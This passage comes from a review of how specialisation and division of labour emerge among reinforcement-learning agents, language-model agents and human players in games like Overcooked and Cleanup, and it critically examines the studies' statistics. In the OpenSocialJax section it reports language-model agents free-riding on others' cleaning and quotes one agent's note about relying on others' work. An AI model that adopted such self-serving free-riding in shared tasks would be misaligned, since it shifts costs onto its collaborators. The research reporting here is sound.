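Here f_i is subtask i's share of the work, and s_i is 2 if both agents can do it at once and 1 if only one can. If 40% of the work has room for only one agent, S = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 1.43. A lower S predicts more specialisation. As printed, the full formula can give a higher S for a more congested passage, so its handling of congestion is worth checking before reusing it.

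Mieczkowski and colleagues first trained pairs of agents in 3,200 kitchens and measured specialisation by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two agents' effort is identical and 1 when they share no tasks. Most pairs scored near one extreme or the other, 49% above 0.9 and 22% below 0.1. The correlation between S and specialisation was −0.49, so the prediction accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

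Agents also specialised more in larger kitchens, so a second experiment kept every kitchen at 5 × 5 squares, and the correlation strengthened to −0.67. Adding a second pot cut the average divergence from 0.68 to 0.28. A classifier based on S correctly sorted 91% of test cases into high and low specialisation, although the published scores are consistent with a test of only 11 cases and one error.

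Specialisation can also be a sign of poor learning. In a third experiment, the best strategy for a three-onion soup was for both agents to do everything. As the kitchens grew, average divergence rose from 0.31 to 0.75 and reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that agents settle for narrow roles when there is too much to explore. When the agents could not reach the extra space, kitchen size and specialisation were almost uncorrelated (−0.04), which supports this explanation.

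In the smallest of those kitchens, specialisation also varied greatly between random seeds. Ten runs had an average divergence of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.48, which is close to the largest spread possible for that average. About three pairs must have specialised almost completely and about seven hardly at all, although all ten had the same kitchen, recipe and learning rule. The first two experiments kept only the best-performing seed for each kitchen, so their results can't show this variation.

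It isn't clear what the formula predicts for Cleanup. Several agents can clean or harvest at once, which favours generalists. But waste arrives at a fixed rate, so a third or fourth cleaner adds little, which favours specialists. The formula also leaves out the time lost in switching tasks, and in Cleanup every switch means a walk across the map.

An uneven workload in Overcooked is not always a division of labour. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, whose Cleanup agents split into cleaners and eaters, used the same training recipe in two kitchens. In one, about 69% of the first agent's choices were to load onions and 72% of the second's were to wait, but each could deliver soup alone, so they didn't need each other. In the other kitchen, which forces agents to cooperate, the pair made about 7.6 deliveries and neither agent could make any alone. Running each agent by itself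 is an easy way to tell these cases apart.

### Two earlier games

In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Leibo, Perolat and colleagues compared one shared network with several separate ones in a game about eating shrubs. Agents earned more by sticking to one type of shrub, and eating one type helped the other to grow. Each "species" of agent had its own network, and a species became more common wherever it earned more. Populations with four species earned more than those with one, both in total and per agent.

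Leibo and colleagues attribute this specialisation to the same feedback as in Chicken: a slight early preference for one shrub grows into a role. A single network has to learn both roles and a rule for choosing between them. Separate species still did better in a version of the game where one role earned far more reward than the other, as in Cleanup.

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated world where agents grow and trade apples and bananas. The designers made each agent good at growing one fruit and gave it a preference for the other, so part of the specialisation was built in. But when the two fruits grew in different areas, some agents took on a role that nobody had assigned, buying fruit where it was cheap and carrying it to where it was expensive.

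### Language models that learn from their own notes

Language-model agents can divide into cleaners and harvesters without changes to their weights. In *OpenSocialJax* (October 2026), Guo and colleagues put five copies of a model into a version of Cleanup with hidden rules for making cleaning tools. They tested eight models on three seeds each. For each seed, the map and rules stayed the same across five trials of up to 400 steps.

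The agents could not talk to each other or see each other's scores. Between trials, each kept a record of its own experience and a short list of lessons it had written. The copies therefore differed only in where they were, what they saw and what they wrote down.

The effective number of cleaners fell over the trials for seven of the eight models. Total cleaning separates division of labour from free-riding:

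| Model | Effective number of cleaners | Later trials | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | fell, but stayed the highest | cleaning dipped slightly, returns held up | division of labour |
| Gemma 4 31B | fell | cleaning and returns held up | division of labour |
| GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | fell | less cleaning, lower returns | free-riding |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | fell | cleaning dipped slightly, returns fell | unclear |
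| Qwen3.5-4B | rose | more cleaning | slow to learn the tools |

If each model were equally likely to go up or down, at least seven of the eight would go down about 4% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because all eight models played on the same three maps. The evidence from any one model is weaker still.

The agents' notes suggest how free-riding spread. Each agent saw only its own apples, so one that had harvested while others cleaned could conclude that harvesting had worked. One such agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." A written lesson like this made the agent more likely to harvest again, just as a good harvest does in learners that update their weights.

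The Claude Opus 5.5 teams earned the most without being the most specialised. They shared the cleaning most widely and had some of the most even returns. Some of their agents also divided the cleaning into two jobs, with one group lightening dark waste and another clearing it.

#### Mixed teams

Claude Opus 5.5 was the lone cooperator in the mixed group of five models described earlier. Its share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team ate more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. But Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

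The cleaning role in these teams seems to have stayed with the same model when the models changed seats, rather than being assigned by chance, as can happen among identical learners. However, three seeds are too few to rule out an effect of the maps.

In the companion game, OpenHarvest, eaten apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. When Claude Opus 5.5 played with copies of itself, it left apples to regrow and kept the orchard alive longer than other models did. In a mixed team, the other agents ate whatever it left, so it stopped holding back. A split like the one in Cleanup, where one agent can clean the river for all five, is possible only if one agent's effort can replace another's. OpenHarvest doesn't meet this condition because one agent's restraint doesn't stop the others from eating the apples.

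### A model trained to hand out roles

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others, each with a written role. The copies share the same weights, and training gives each the same credit for the group's result.

Training can therefore change which roles the model assigns and how well it performs them. An agent's instructions, and what it has seen since receiving them, determine whether it acts as a tester or a programmer at a given moment. In *OpenSocialJax*, by contrast, nobody assigned roles and the weights never changed.

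As training went on, hiring in software tasks shifted away from building roles, whose share fell by 25.8 percentage points, while the share of checking roles rose by 13.5 and lead roles by 11.5. In research tasks, hiring moved from researchers to checkers. Plans that divided the programming among several agents fell from 71% to 36% of software projects, while plans in which one agent wrote most of the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%.

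A reviewer gets the same credit as a builder, so these roles carry no penalty like the one a cleaner faces in Cleanup. The division of labour accounted for only part of the improvement in performance. With eight hires, the score on a test of mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%, but across the benchmarks, a single agent that could write as much text in total recovered about four fifths of the average gain. The organisation's main advantage was speed, as it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

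Training on a shared reward did not make the agents reliable contributors in other settings. In a public-goods game, they gave 81% of their tokens on average at training step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half by step 200. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. Zarov and colleagues report these results for one trained model, so it's unknown whether a second training run would produce the same roles.

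Two other studies from 2026 also found roles that nobody had assigned. In *LangMARL*, two coding agents at first solved the same problems in the same way. After five rounds of training, one wrote the code and the other reviewed it. *LangMARL* judges each agent's contribution separately, and performance dropped in two other games when the researchers switched to a shared reward. The *Avalon-M1* results show that separate credit isn't always necessary.

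In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), the split formed faster when agents had complementary skills, but agents with the same skills ended up almost as specialised. The paper's measure of how fixed the division of labour had become levelled off at 0.985 for agents with complementary skills and 0.972 for agents with the same skills.

### People playing Clean Up

In 2025, Hughes and colleagues published an experiment in which 120 people played Clean Up in groups of five. The data first appeared in a 2021 preprint. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, and players earned money for their points. In half of the episodes, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had cleaned. In the other half, the other players all looked alike and people saw only their own bar.

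Hughes and colleagues also trained two populations of 120 learning agents, one for each condition, and tested them in groups of five. The agents had the concern for reputation described earlier, which mainly penalised an agent for cleaning less than the group average. In the anonymous condition, they received heavily distorted information about who had cleaned.

| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
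|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group return, in points | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning, whole group | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The people and the agents played with different settings, so only the changes between conditions are comparable. Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable. Human groups earned 80% as much when anonymous as when identifiable, while agents earned 56% as much. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless write that human groups fail when anonymous.

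Reputation is a plausible reason for the difference. On a seven-point scale, people rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 when identifiable and 1.8 when anonymous. However, the identifiable condition also gave them more information, because the bars showed how much cleaning was going on. This could help people decide when to go to the river even if they didn't care about their reputation. Showing the group's total cleaning in the anonymous condition would separate the two effects.

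#### Did people take turns?

Hughes and colleagues conclude that people and agents both solved the problem by taking turns. Their score depends on the order in which players enter the river. Each entry gets a recency value, which is 1 if the same player made the previous entry. The value falls by 0.25 for each entry that others have made in between, down to 0. The turn-taking score is one minus the average value. Ignoring the first few entries of an episode, some simple patterns would score as follows:

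| Who enters the river | Score |
|---|---|
| The same player every time | 0 |
| Two players, alternating | 0.25 |
| Three players, in strict rotation | 0.50 |
| Four players, in strict rotation | 0.75 |
| Five players, in strict rotation | 1 |
| Five players, in random order | 0.59 |

For a given number of players who clean, the score is highest when they rotate strictly. If two players did all the cleaning, the score could not exceed 0.25, so an average of 0.62 is strong evidence against a sharp split. In many episodes, at least four of the five people must have gone to the river.

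It is much weaker evidence that people took turns in any orderly way. Five players entering at random would score 0.59, and the human groups scored 0.58 when anonymous and 0.62 when identifiable. A random order in which nobody entered twice in a row would score 0.68. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, above both random baselines, so they probably rotated to some extent. In both conditions, the people may just have gone to the river whenever it looked dirty.

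Groups with higher turn-taking scores earned more. A statistical analysis attributes to turn-taking 29% of the gain that humans got from being identifiable, and 47% of the gain that agents got. But the score also rises when more players help clean, so the higher earnings may not come from taking turns.

Neither group divided the river into territories. The territoriality score, which is higher when players clean in different places, fell when players were identifiable.

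None of these scores measures how evenly people shared the work. A visit to the river counts as one entry whether the player removes one tile or fifty. Some people may have cleaned much more than others in every episode, but Hughes and colleagues don't report each person's share. If the logs still exist, computing the effective number of cleaners for each episode, and for all seven episodes of a condition together, would show whether they did.

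#### Why the learning agents shared the cleaning

The agents' objective discouraged a fixed split. It penalised an agent about 15 times as heavily for cleaning less than the average as for cleaning more, so a pure harvester had a reason to clean whenever it could tell that others were doing more. The count of past cleaning also faded within a few dozen steps, so no agent could do its share early and then harvest for the rest of the episode. Benevolent agents, which often split sharply into cleaners and harvesters, have no such reason to match each other's cleaning.

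The way the agents trained probably mattered too. Each episode used five agents drawn at random from the 120, so no agent had a regular partner to do the cleaning. Each condition had only one trained population, so its 24 test groups count as one training run.

#### What cleaning cost the people who did it

People had some selfish reason to clean. Hughes and colleagues classed a player as a cooperator in an episode if they cleaned on at least 76 steps. When nobody reached that level, players ate about 110 apples each. A lone cooperator ate about 150. When all five cooperated, each ate about 372, but a single defector among four cooperators ate about 466. Players therefore gained by defecting when everyone else cooperated ("greed") but not when everyone else defected ("fear"), as in the language-model version in *OpenSocialJax*.

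Within a group of human players, each extra step of cleaning was associated with about one apple fewer for the person who did it. Across groups, each extra step of cleaning per person was associated with 3.7 more apples per person. A player who did most of the cleaning would therefore have collected fewer apples than the others in the group, but would have lost less than a pure cleaner, which eats none. These figures come from what people chose to do, so differences in skill may explain part of them.

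#### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments like this one are slow and expensive, and *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) suggests that language models can replace the human players only at the start of a game. In a standard public-goods game, eight of eleven models gave about as much as people do in the first round. Human contributions usually decline after that, but the models' did not. Allowing players to punish each other raises contributions among people, but it lowered them for four of the nine models where a comparison was possible. Models and people differ most in the later rounds, and roles take many rounds to form.
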